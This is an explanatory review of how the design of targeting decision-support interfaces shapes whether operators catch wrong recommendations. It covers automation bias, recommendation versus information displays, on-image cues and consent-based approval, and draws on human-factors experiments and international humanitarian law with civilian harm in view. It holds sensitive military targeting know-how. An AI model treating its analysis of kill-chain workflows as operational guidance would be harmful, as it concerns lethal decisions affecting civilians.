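# How interface design changes decisions when a targeting system gives bad advice, and what that means for civilians

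## How a targeting recommendation reaches the person who decides

Military targeting means choosing people, objects and places to act against, matching a weapon or other means to each, and checking the result. Armed forces now do part of this work with decision support systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System. These programs gather data and propose or rank options but leave the formal decision to a person. The operator is the person who reviews the output and approves a target, rejects it or passes it to someone more senior.

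The interface connects the program to the operator. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an interface as all the components that give a user information and controls for a task. These include labels, coloured boxes, confidence figures, buttons, default settings and the time limit. Every targeting system is sometimes wrong. The research question is whether the design of the interface changes how often the operator notices an error, and what happens to civilians when the operator misses one.

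### One nomination, step by step

A nomination is a person, object or place that the system or an analyst puts forward as a possible target. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an undated interactive piece by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional nomination. First, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in one month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then draws an electronic boundary around the building, and the software logs every phone that crosses it.

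The analyst on shift first sees an alert that a SIM card has entered the area, and orders more surveillance. Soon the phone sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The original message is on the screen, but the analyst does not know the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so in practice the analyst cannot check the translation.

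Next the system matches the SIM card to its registered owner, a 30-year-old man named Christo, and shows a risk score from 1 to 10 for how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. He scores 7, the threshold at which the system classifies someone as a member. The operator has three minutes to review the evidence and confirm or reject the rating, because the army treats the threat as imminent. The evidence includes social media posts with machine-translated captions, a list of contacts (about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army), six phone calls to its members in two weeks, and three camera sightings near one of its bases. The operator reads only some of this evidence before confirming the rating.

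The system then generates an intelligence report, and the unit's command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone. On the live feed, software identifies three trucks and some large boxes or crates, and labels the four people loading them as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably linked to recent attacks. An urgent recommendation to strike goes up the chain of command before the convoy can leave.

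By this point people have made two main judgements, that Christo is a fighter and that the crates hold something military. Both rest on a translation, a phone registration, a score and a set of object labels that nobody has checked. If the translation is wrong, that error started the three-minute clock, which then left no time to find it. Airwars invented the story to expose such failures, so it cannot show how common they are, but Airwars says militaries use the technologies in it today.

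Official doctrine describes a slower route with more people on it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, in the edition of November 2021, has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Staff develop targets. A nomination goes on a candidate list while analysts establish its identity, location, function and significance and write a description. Intelligence staff check the quality of the work, and a board with legal advisers validates the target or does not. Protected places go on a no-strike list.
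3. Staff work out which lawful means could achieve the effect, and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval to a list in order of priority.
5. Units plan and carry out the mission.
6. Staff assess the effects, including civilian casualties.

That is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that staff know about in advance. Christo's case looks more like dynamic targeting, which is for targets that appear too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) divides it into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. NATO still requires a legal assessment before any engagement, but staff have much less time for the checks. Under the doctrine, commanders may have to accept more risk for the most time-sensitive targets.

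On either route, "the person who decides" is usually several people, so when an analyst accepts a wrong label, the commander may receive it as a finding of the intelligence staff, with no sign that it began as a score on a screen.

### Why this is not an autonomous weapon, and when it comes close

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these weapons from decision support systems by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts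 on it. The US Patriot air-defence missile system can fall into either category, because it has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

The distinction is sound, but it relies heavily on the operator. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating these systems as benign just because a human makes the final decision, since the software already shapes which targets that human considers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written by Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the committee, raises a related concern about systems that combine several analyses into one output. People once made a judgement at each stage, but the operator of such a system can only approve or refuse the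 resulting plan. Blanchard and Bruun go further and warn that an operator who approves passively effectively turns a decision support system into an autonomous weapon.

These are reasoned warnings. Blanchard and Bruun drew on earlier research, published literature and consultations with experts, and Holland Michel drew on interviews and desk research. They did not set out to measure how often operators passively approve recommendations or which screens cause them to. Measuring either would require experiments, with terms defined more precisely than "rubber stamp".

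### Bad advice, and the ways of getting it wrong

Bad advice is output that is wrong on the facts. Three kinds matter most for civilians.

The obvious error is *false identification*. If Christo is a baker with cousins in the army, the score of seven is a false identification, and the evidence against it would be about him.

*Missed civilians* are a different problem, because the target may be genuine. For example, the software might correctly identify a truck but overlook the family in the house behind it. An operator who checks only whether the target is correct will not notice the error.

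*Out-of-date records* were once accurate. For example, a database may still list a building as a barracks after the soldiers have left and a school has moved in. The image may look normal, so the operator has little reason to doubt the entry unless the interface shows how old it is or puts a recent source beside it.

A wrong approval occurs when an operator approves a nomination that should have been rejected. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call acting on wrong advice a *commission error*. They call it an *omission error* when someone fails to notice or do something because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose the drone software outlines the four people by the trucks but draws no box around a fifth, a child in one of the cabs. An operator who looks only inside the boxes commits an omission error, even though no recommendation on the screen was false.

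Blanchard and Bruun borrow a definition of automation bias from the political scientist Ingvild Bode, in which people trust automated output more than their own critical thinking. An experimenter cannot observe that state of mind, so a definition based on conduct is easier to test. Under such a definition, automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to look further, when other available evidence contradicts it. Airwars presents the three-minute limit as a cause of automation bias, and perhaps it is, but this definition applies only if the analyst had other evidence available. An analyst who cannot read the dialect and has no translator lacks the means to disagree, unlike one who ignores a correct translation next to the wrong one. Training against bias would not help the first analyst, but a second source on the screen might.

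The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, even when it is as good as a human's. Aversion can protect civilians, because an averse operator approves fewer strikes based on the software's recommendations, but it can also endanger them, because the same operator may discount a software warning that civilians are present. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

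### How experiments measure reliance

The most direct measure is agreement with wrong advice. The experimenter prepares cases with known answers, makes the system wrong on some of them, and calculates the share of wrong recommendations that participants accept. The experimenter also needs the share of right recommendations they accept, because someone who rejects everything scores perfectly on the first measure but also rejects all the correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting few of the wrong recommendations and most of the right ones.

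A second method looks at switching. Participants judge a case alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ are informative, and the measure is the share of them in which participants change their minds. When answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

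Suppose a participant puts the chance that a man is a fighter at 40%, the system shows 80%, and the participant settles on 60%. The participant has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means the participant ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. Whether a high weight is good depends on whether the advice is right, so this measure too needs cases in which the system errs. In studies of interfaces, measuring the weight may also change the behaviour under study, because participants must commit to an answer before they see the advice. That is itself a forced pause, meaning a step that makes the operator stop, check or commit to a judgement before approving.

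Researchers also compare accuracy with and without the aid, and they record decision time. Decision time is the hardest measure to interpret, because a four-second decision may mean that the case was easy or that the participant did not look at it.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A system nominates 100 people, 90 fighters and 10 civilians, and recommends striking all of them. Three operators, A, B and C, review the whole list. In the last row, C reviews the same list without seeing any recommendations.

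| Operator | Fighters approved (of 90) | Civilians approved (of 10) | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| C | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| C, without the system | 79 | 4 | none to measure | 85% |

A and B agree with the system equally often, but A has caught every error, while B has approved all ten civilians and rejected ten fighters. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether anyone is checking the recommendations.

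C's two rows are more troubling. With the system, C's accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, which would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, but the number of civilians approved rises from four to ten. Accuracy still improves because fighters outnumber civilians nine to one on the list, so eleven extra correct approvals outweigh six extra wrong ones. C was probably quick as well. The makers of an efficiency-oriented design judge it mainly by speed, the number of decisions handled and low effort for the operator, and by those measures C with the system would look like the ideal user.

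### What the law asks of the person deciding

The three duties that most directly affect the operator appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but customary law imposes very similar duties on all states.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption applies to places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

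Under the rule of *precautions*, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. NATO interprets "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances and with the information reasonably available at the time.

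*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so some civilian harm can be lawful. In what follows, civilian harm means death, injury or loss suffered by civilians, whether or not the attack broke the law.

Each kind of bad advice undermines a different part of this reasoning. A false identification undermines distinction, because the operator can no longer correctly tell what is civilian from what is military. If the system misses civilians, the operator may judge proportionality in good faith but will underestimate the civilian harm. An old record shows whether an object offered a military advantage in the past, but the treaty requires one in the circumstances "ruling at the time".

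Christo's score is also hard to reconcile with the rule on doubt, because the treaty sets no numerical threshold. When a system turns every seven into "member of the opposing army", its design fixes how much doubt is tolerable before the operator sees the case. If the screen shows the label more prominently than the seven, the operator may not realise that there was any doubt to resolve. The ICRC holds that people must make these legal judgements themselves, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough to decide whether something is a military objective. It asks for designs that let users check the output against another source and give them time to deliberate. Both are features of the interface, so a particular design can be tested for them.

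### Three questions for judging a study

Many experiments show that people follow wrong advice, but a designer can learn which feature to change only from experiments that compared different interfaces.

A study can measure how often operators approve wrong recommendations only if some of the recommendations are wrong. If the system never errs, an operator who checks carefully and one who approves everything produce the same results. Such a study can still show that an interface is faster.

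*Were civilians among the outcomes?* A yes means only that participants could mistakenly approve an attack on simulated civilians. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed at least 157 people. Whatever part software played in that bombing, no laboratory can reproduce harm of that kind. Simulated civilians still change the task, because someone who believes that one of the two errors kills a child may weigh a false alarm against a miss quite differently from someone sorting X-ray images or aircraft symbols.

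A study can still be useful if the answer to one of these questions is no. A medical experiment that varied the screens and planted errors may reveal more about a warning label than a military exercise in which the software was always right, but applying its findings to a targeting cell relies on argument rather than data. No published experiment with serving targeting staff appears to earn a clear yes on all three questions.

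## Showing information or recommending an action

The designer has to decide what the operator will see once the software has given Christo a seven. The screen could show the phone records, the camera sightings and the translated message, and leave the conclusion to the operator. It could place Christo in a list of nominations ranked by priority. It could show a single recommendation to strike, with a button to approve it. Or the system could begin the strike by itself and give the operator a short time to call it off. The evidence is equally likely to be wrong in all four designs, but each design leaves the operator less to judge than the one before. Experiments on this choice go back to at least 1990.

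### Stages and levels of automation

Researchers often describe the choice with a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can do in part or in full. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, apply it to military command. With Christo's case as the example, the stages are:

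1. Acquiring information, such as logging his phone and intercepting his message.
2. Analysing information, such as translating the message and calculating the risk score.
3. Selecting a decision, such as recommending a strike.
4. Carrying the decision out, which here means releasing the weapon.

Information automation helps people acquire and analyse information, while decision automation helps them choose an action and carry it out. A system can have a lot of automation at one of these four stages and little at another. The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, automates the first three stages to a fairly high level but leaves a person in control of the final action.

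Each stage also has levels. *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) describes a range that starts with a person working unaided. At higher levels, the machine offers a complete set of alternatives, then a preferred set, and finally does the task itself with little or no oversight. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives a simpler example, using alarms. A master alarm reports only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the problem does more of the analysis, and one that also advises a response extends into the decision stage. Researchers say a system has a higher "degree of automation" if it does more within a stage or takes over a later one.

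Analysis and decision are harder to separate in targeting than the scheme suggests. A threshold like the one in Christo's case brings a risk score very close to a recommendation, even though the score looks like analysis. A 1990 air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury gives some support to this reading. Its recommendation concerned only the identity of a target, and Parasuraman and colleagues class it as decision automation. On that view, a label such as "hostile" belongs with the recommendations, even if the screen has no button for a strike.

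### What happened when the aid was wrong

In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, participants identified and engaged air targets with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid gave them either status information about the target or a recommendation about what the target was. Imperfect advice harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation than when participants had to decide for themselves from the status information.

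Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended the comparison to a more realistic simulation of the path from sensor to shooter. The screen had a battlefield map, a task window and a communications module. The map showed enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, artillery in green and a friendly headquarters in blue. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The researchers gave them four kinds of aid. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the results as follows.

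| Aid | What the participant saw | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar data | Improved | No significant fall |
| Ranked list | All possible pairings in order of priority | Improved more | Fell sharply |
| Top three | The three best pairings | Improved more again | Fell sharply |
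| Single best | One pairing | Improved most | Fell sharply |

Correct decision aids also made participants significantly faster, which helps when a target may move. An army that tested the aids only when their advice was correct would have good reason to choose the kind that recommends a single best answer.

When the aid put a wrong pairing at the top of the ranked list, accuracy fell sharply, even though the list contained every possible pairing, including the right one. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference between information and decision aids by who judges the value of each option. A participant with the information aid has to compare the distances and decide which pairing is best. With a ranked list, the aid has already made that comparison, and the participant may never check the data behind it.

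Parasuraman and colleagues conclude from this that designers of high-risk systems should automate information to a high level but decisions only to a moderate one. The experiment seems to support a stricter limit on automating decisions, because even the ranked list, the lowest level of decision automation that Rovira and her co-authors tested, didn't protect participants.

Reliability mattered as well, in a rather uncomfortable way. The aids gave correct recommendations 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and the damage from wrong advice was more prominent at 80%. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance: people who rarely see an error stop expecting one. A better algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. The number that gets through depends on both:

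wrong approvals = recommendations × (1 − reliability) × share of wrong recommendations accepted

If a targeting system makes 100 recommendations and is 60% reliable, 40 are wrong, and operators who accept 35% of those make 14 wrong approvals. If the system is 80% reliable, only 20 are wrong, but operators who now accept 80% of those make 16 wrong approvals. These acceptance rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Halving the software's errors reduces wrong approvals only if the share of errors that operators accept less than doubles.

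The experiment addresses interface and error well, since it compared displays and included wrong advice, but it had no civilians. Every target was an enemy unit, and a mistake meant attacking a less dangerous one or sending the wrong unit to attack. Parasuraman and colleagues also don't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell from their account how precise the results are. Parasuraman helped produce the four-stage model, the experiment and the later account of it, so tests by other researchers are particularly valuable.

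### Alternatives the operator never sees

A single recommendation can hide the fact that another candidate scored almost as high. Suppose the software examines five vehicles near a rocket launch site and recommends striking a white truck, which scored 71, while a van scored 69. An operator who sees only the truck can check the evidence against it, which may look sound, but would need to see both scores to learn that the software rated the two vehicles almost equally.

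St. John and colleagues argue for keeping such alternatives on the screen. Their example is a naval task in which an operator must choose which available aircraft to send to intercept an unknown aircraft that has entered the airspace. The choice depends on fuel, speed, airspace restrictions and schedules, and under time pressure a person may fix on one or two options and overlook better ones. Software can evaluate many more. Their proposed design would show several options with a score for each on every factor, mark the one the software ranks highest, point out secondary problems with each, and let the operator open the underlying data. They drew the factors from repeated interviews with four experts. Their case rests on design reasoning, though, and the sharp fall with Rovira's ranked list gives some reason to doubt that the display should mark a top option, since operators may then not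 consider the others.

Despite that doubt, a ranked list still gives other options to an operator who distrusts the top item, and to a supervisor who reviews the decision later. With a single answer, both would have to work out the alternatives themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues add that people who use decision automation may stop producing options of their own.

In targeting, though, the alternative that matters most for civilians may be absent from both displays. A list of nominations ranks people and places to attack. It has no row for waiting until a translator comes on shift, sending the drone round again, or leaving everyone on the list alone, so an operator who rejects the first nomination finds only other targets below it. In *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Qalyoen (2026) discusses a related tendency called action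 bias, a preference for acting when gathering more information would be more careful, and suggests that fast recommendations can strengthen it. The thesis examines Lavender, a system the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify people in Gaza as possible targets. Qalyoen drew on journalism, academic literature and official statements and did not run an interface experiment, so the suggestion is plausible but untested.

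Work on the Tomahawk cruise missile shows why designers are still drawn to a single answer. Operators can redirect a tactical Tomahawk after launch, and St. John and colleagues consider the mental calculations about as hard as those for intercepting an aircraft. Parasuraman and colleagues cite research by Cummings and Guerlain on these missiles as an example of the heavy workload of supervising several vehicles at once. Comparing every missile with every possible target while the missiles are in the air may be too much for one person.

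Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, accepts that less automation means more work for the operator. She argues that efficiency still should not be the main consideration, because a decision aid can be highly efficient but ineffective if its algorithm lacks the knowledge needed for a correct decision. Software for redirecting a missile might calculate the flight time perfectly but have no record that a school has moved into the barracks. Keeping operators involved in the comparison lets them supply that missing knowledge, if they have it. Cummings thinks this involvement is worth the additional workload where the environment changes quickly and no algorithm can cover every condition. Her argument is about what a decision aid should be for, and it does not establish how often a Tomahawk operator would accept a wrong target under each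 design.

### The engine-fire simulation

The most quoted figures on wrong recommendations come from aviation. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) used a simulated flight to examine how electronic checklists affect pilots' decisions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist advised it, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error.

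The gap is large, but its strength as evidence depends on how many pilots took part, and Jovchevski and colleagues give percentages without group sizes. If each group had four pilots, the gap would be the difference between three people and one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If each group had 20, chance would do so less than 1% of the time. Without the group sizes, these figures should not be the basis for an argument about targeting.

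It is also unclear which feature of the checklist misled the pilots. Mosier and colleagues note that electronic checklists can, for example, keep track of skipped items, which a pilot might reasonably take as a sign that the system is monitoring the situation. The study therefore compares two whole checklists, whereas Rovira and her co-authors changed the form of the advice within one simulation. The study still shows trained people acting on a wrong recommendation with contrary evidence in front of them. Cummings reports a starker case from Skitka and colleagues, who asked people to monitor gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 participants, 39 made commission errors, even though they could have checked the automated directives.

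Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the advice without consulting readily available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about contrary evidence but follows the advice anyway. A designer could help an operator who wouldn't otherwise look for a second source by putting one on the screen, but this wouldn't help an operator who reads it and assumes that the software must know better. Researchers can't tell the two biases apart from accuracy scores alone, so they would also have to record what participants opened or looked at before answering.

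### Do decision aids always do more damage?

Evidence beyond a few simulations supports the idea that more automation helps more when it is right and hurts more when it is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It is the basis of the lumberjack model, named for the principle that a taller tree falls harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload drops, but people cope less well when the automation fails, partly because they have lost track of the situation. Teaching slides from NASA present the same pattern and suggest that a more transparent system could reduce the damage. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead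 of only supporting analysis.

As with operator C, average accuracy can hide this damage, and the more reliable the aid, the more damage on the wrong cases it can hide. Compare a recommendation with a plain information display, and suppose that the recommendation raises accuracy by *b* percentage points when it is right and lowers it by *c* points when it is wrong. If it is right in a share *r* of cases, then:

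average gain = *r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × *c*

If a system is right 80% of the time, a gain of 5 points on the cases it gets right cancels out a loss of 20 points on the cases it gets wrong. At 95% reliability, the same gain cancels out a loss of 95 points, which would mean that operators given a recommendation miss almost every error they would have caught with the information display.

Some researchers doubt that the model applies outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested its predictions with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and did not find the expected trade-off. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the same two researchers question whether the existing performance data can support design decisions in complex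 workplaces, and whether levels of automation offer designers useful guidance. Defenders of the model have replied that features of the nuclear simulation and its measures limit the conclusions it can support.

This dispute matters for targeting because targeting staff are trained and their work is complex. Expertise alone probably doesn't protect them enough. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings by Dratsch and others (2023), in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. A later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. A more promising explanation for the nuclear result is that experts in a control room usually have several independent ways to find out what the plant is doing. Some targeting cells may have this too, but an analyst with three minutes,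 one screen and a translation that nobody can check is much more like Rovira's participants, and arguably worse off.

The last point also limits the case for information aids. They left Rovira's participants free to make their own comparison, which helps only if the information is sound. If the software mistranslates Christo's message, the operator still sees a man announcing an attack, even if the display recommends nothing. The display presents errors in acquiring or analysing information as evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues allow very high automation at these stages, particularly where the algorithms are highly reliable, but in targeting the algorithms that acquire and analyse information may not be that reliable.

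*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to offer another contrary result. In the experiment, 31 Belgian officer cadets played drone operators on a simulated battlefield. Each grey cell on a grid represented ten allied soldiers, and a white cell represented an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult cases, an attack would put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of dying depending on their distance from the enemy. The cadets worked with three displays. One showed only a blue outline to help them judge distances, another added a 12-step scale of the risk to allies, and the third replaced the scale with a recommendation to attack or hold fire, whichever had the lower expected loss.

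The display made no significant difference to how often the cadets attacked, but the attack rate could hardly have shown whether they were following the advice or using their own judgement. If 20 allies each face a 20% risk, an attack has an expected loss of four lives, against five for holding fire, so the system recommends attacking. At a 30% risk the expected loss is six, and it recommends holding fire. Across all 15 combinations of numbers and risks, there are seven recommendations to attack, seven to hold fire and one tie. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would therefore have attacked in about half of the difficult cases, and the cadets actually attacked in 54% of them across the three displays.

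The share of choices with the lowest expected loss is more informative. Across easy and difficult cases, it was 95.8% with the recommendation and 92.6% with the risk scale, a statistically significant difference. Neither figure differed significantly from the 94.1% that the cadets achieved with the outline alone. The recommendation apparently moved some decisions towards the answer the researchers had defined as best. The system always followed its rule correctly, so it is unknown what the cadets would have done with bad advice. Salatino and colleagues' experiment does not contradict Rovira's finding, because it included neither wrong advice nor civilian casualties.

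### Approval by consent and by non-objection

The cadets did feel less responsible with either aid than with the outline. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 84 with the outline, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both drops from the outline were significant, but the difference between the two aids fell just short of significance. An indirect measure of their sense of control, how long the interval between a key press and a tone seemed to them, showed no effect of the display. The cadets had confirmed each choice with another key press, so they always took the final action themselves.

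Feeling less responsible may make people more likely to make mistakes. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors. She suggests that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions. If so, the way people give approval would matter even when the evidence on the screen stays the same.

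Under approval by consent, the system doesn't act until the operator agrees. Under approval by non-objection, which engineers call management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Crews of the Patriot missile system in Iraq, for example, had ten seconds to veto its solution. Both arrangements can show the same target with the same evidence. But if the operator is distracted, overloaded or undecided, or the connection drops, a system that requires consent doesn't strike and the army may lose an opportunity, while one that requires only non-objection does strike and may kill a civilian.

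Non-objection is reasonable when delay is likely to kill people, as it may be when a missile is approaching a city. The case for it is much weaker when the target is a building that analysts have watched for a month. Rovira's participants and the Belgian cadets all had to make an active choice, so their results can't be used to estimate how many more wrong approvals a switch to non-objection would cause.

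A designer can use different defaults for different actions. A system could require the operator's consent for a strike but let a warning take effect unless the operator objects. If the system detected a possible child in the truck's cab, it would halt the attack unless the operator overrode the warning. False warnings would delay some lawful strikes, and operators who saw too many of them might begin to override warnings by habit.

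## Boxes, highlights and other cues placed on the image

When an operator works from video, much of the software's advice appears as marks on the picture, like the labels on the drone feed in Christo's case. A box or glow around a figure draws the operator's attention to a place on the screen. An added word or coded colour shows how the software has classified the figure. The software can get either the location or the classification wrong, and the two errors mislead operators in different ways.

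### How a cue directs attention

Searching a busy image without help is slow because people mostly inspect one object at a time until they reach a suspected target. They also commonly miss targets, according to *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), a study of cues in augmented-reality headsets. If a market square contains 40 people and an analyst needs half a second to check each one, finding the one with a rifle will take about ten seconds on average. A correct box around that person would lead the analyst to him at once.

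In attentional tunnelling, a cue holds people's attention so strongly that they overlook other things in view. According to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people often fail to identify a target when the cue marks a different place. The same paper describes a 1993 study by Krupinski and others, which marked possible tumours on radiological images with a complete circle, a dashed circle or two vertical bars. With the complete circle, people were best at detecting targets inside the mark but worst at detecting targets outside it, so it was the best of the three only if the software had put it in the right place.

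*Soft highlighting*, which replaces the hard outline with a fainter, blurred glow, might keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. In one experiment in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016), participants searched grids of 100 items for up to two targets and pressed a button when they were confident that none remained. With soft highlighting they finished sooner and, if anything, missed fewer targets. However, the grids did not move, and the only penalty for missing a target was the sound of a buzzer.

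### Two scenes from a drone feed

Suppose an analyst is watching a courtyard through a drone camera to protect a patrol in the next street. A man crosses the yard with a surveyor's tripod on his shoulder, and the software draws a red box around him with the label "armed person". The box helps the analyst find him immediately, but the label leads the analyst to ask whether the long dark object could be a weapon, rather than what it is. At that resolution, it could be a weapon. The best evidence that the man is a civilian may be a colleague holding a measuring staff on the far side of the yard, whom the analyst could miss because he has no box around him. Removing the label might help, because the analyst would then have to work out what the object was.

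Suppose the software boxes two unarmed men by a well, correctly labels each of them "person", and misses a third man standing in a dark doorway with a rifle. The analyst looks inside both boxes, sees no weapon and reports that the yard is clear, which is an omission error. The error first endangers the patrol. If the man in the doorway opens fire, it also endangers civilians, because the two men by the well are the only people the analyst has noticed in the yard. Removing the labels would not prevent this error, because the analyst would still need a reason to look outside the boxes.

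### Soldiers judging an approaching figure

US Army researchers and their partners tested boxes and soft highlights on 40 active-duty soldiers in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). They had reason to expect tunnelling, because earlier medical research had found that conspicuous cues could lead people to stop searching too early, especially when targets were rare. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded an entry point as a single soldier approached among civilians. The participant had to judge from the soldier's camouflage pattern whether he was friendly or an enemy, then let him pass or shoot. Some uniforms had a pure pattern, and others blended the friendly and enemy patterns almost equally. To test how much of the scene participants were still noticing, the researchers also had them report any civilian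 who appeared in a nearby window.

Every participant did the task under three conditions, with yellow boxes, a soft yellow glow or no cues. The researchers deliberately made some cues wrong. When cues were shown, the approaching soldier always had one, but each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of getting one. About ten civilians were in view at a time, so three or four usually had a false cue. The researchers warned participants about this and asked them to ignore the marked civilians.

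Participants misjudged 6.6% of the soldiers in a pure pattern, 12.2% of those in a 65% blend and 50% of those in a 51% blend, which is no better than guessing. They mistook friends for enemies (31%) about twice as often as enemies for friends (15%). The type of cue had no clear effect on these errors, and neither cue helped participants spot the soldier sooner. They let him come slightly closer before deciding when they had the box (25 metres on average) than when they had the glow or no cue (just over 27 metres).

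Participants also stayed aware of the scene, reporting 87.5% of the civilians who appeared in the windows, with no notable overall difference between the displays. The only hint of tunnelling came with the glow, the supposedly gentler cue. With it, participants reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a set time but only 81% of those who appeared while the participant was looking at the soldier. The glow also frustrated participants more than having no cue did, and several said it made their eyes uncomfortable, perhaps because it seemed to flicker. Soft highlighting may suit still images better than moving ones.

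The experiment does not show that a false box around a civilian is harmless, because participants only decided whether to shoot the approaching soldier, so no false mark could lead them to kill a civilian. The marks also did not indicate whether the soldier was friendly. They were little help in finding him, since only about one mark in four or five was on him and he could appear in only four places. The researchers accept that the false marks may have reduced participants' trust in the cues. The software always marked the soldier, so the experiment did not test the case of the man in the doorway either. It varied the interface and included wrong cues, but it did not measure outcomes for civilians.

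### Cadets deciding whether to shoot

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) used labels that were relevant to the decision in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper. Vision AI is software that detects, tracks and labels objects in video. Trainee officers played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on the ground. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person came into view and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

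Each cadet watched 12 clips, some with correct labels, some with incorrect labels and some with none. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets.

| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
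|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper gives these figures for the rifle-and-camera clips, but they average out to its overall rates for both series. The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the researchers' models. In the blurred footage, the cadets did best with incorrect labels, probably by chance.

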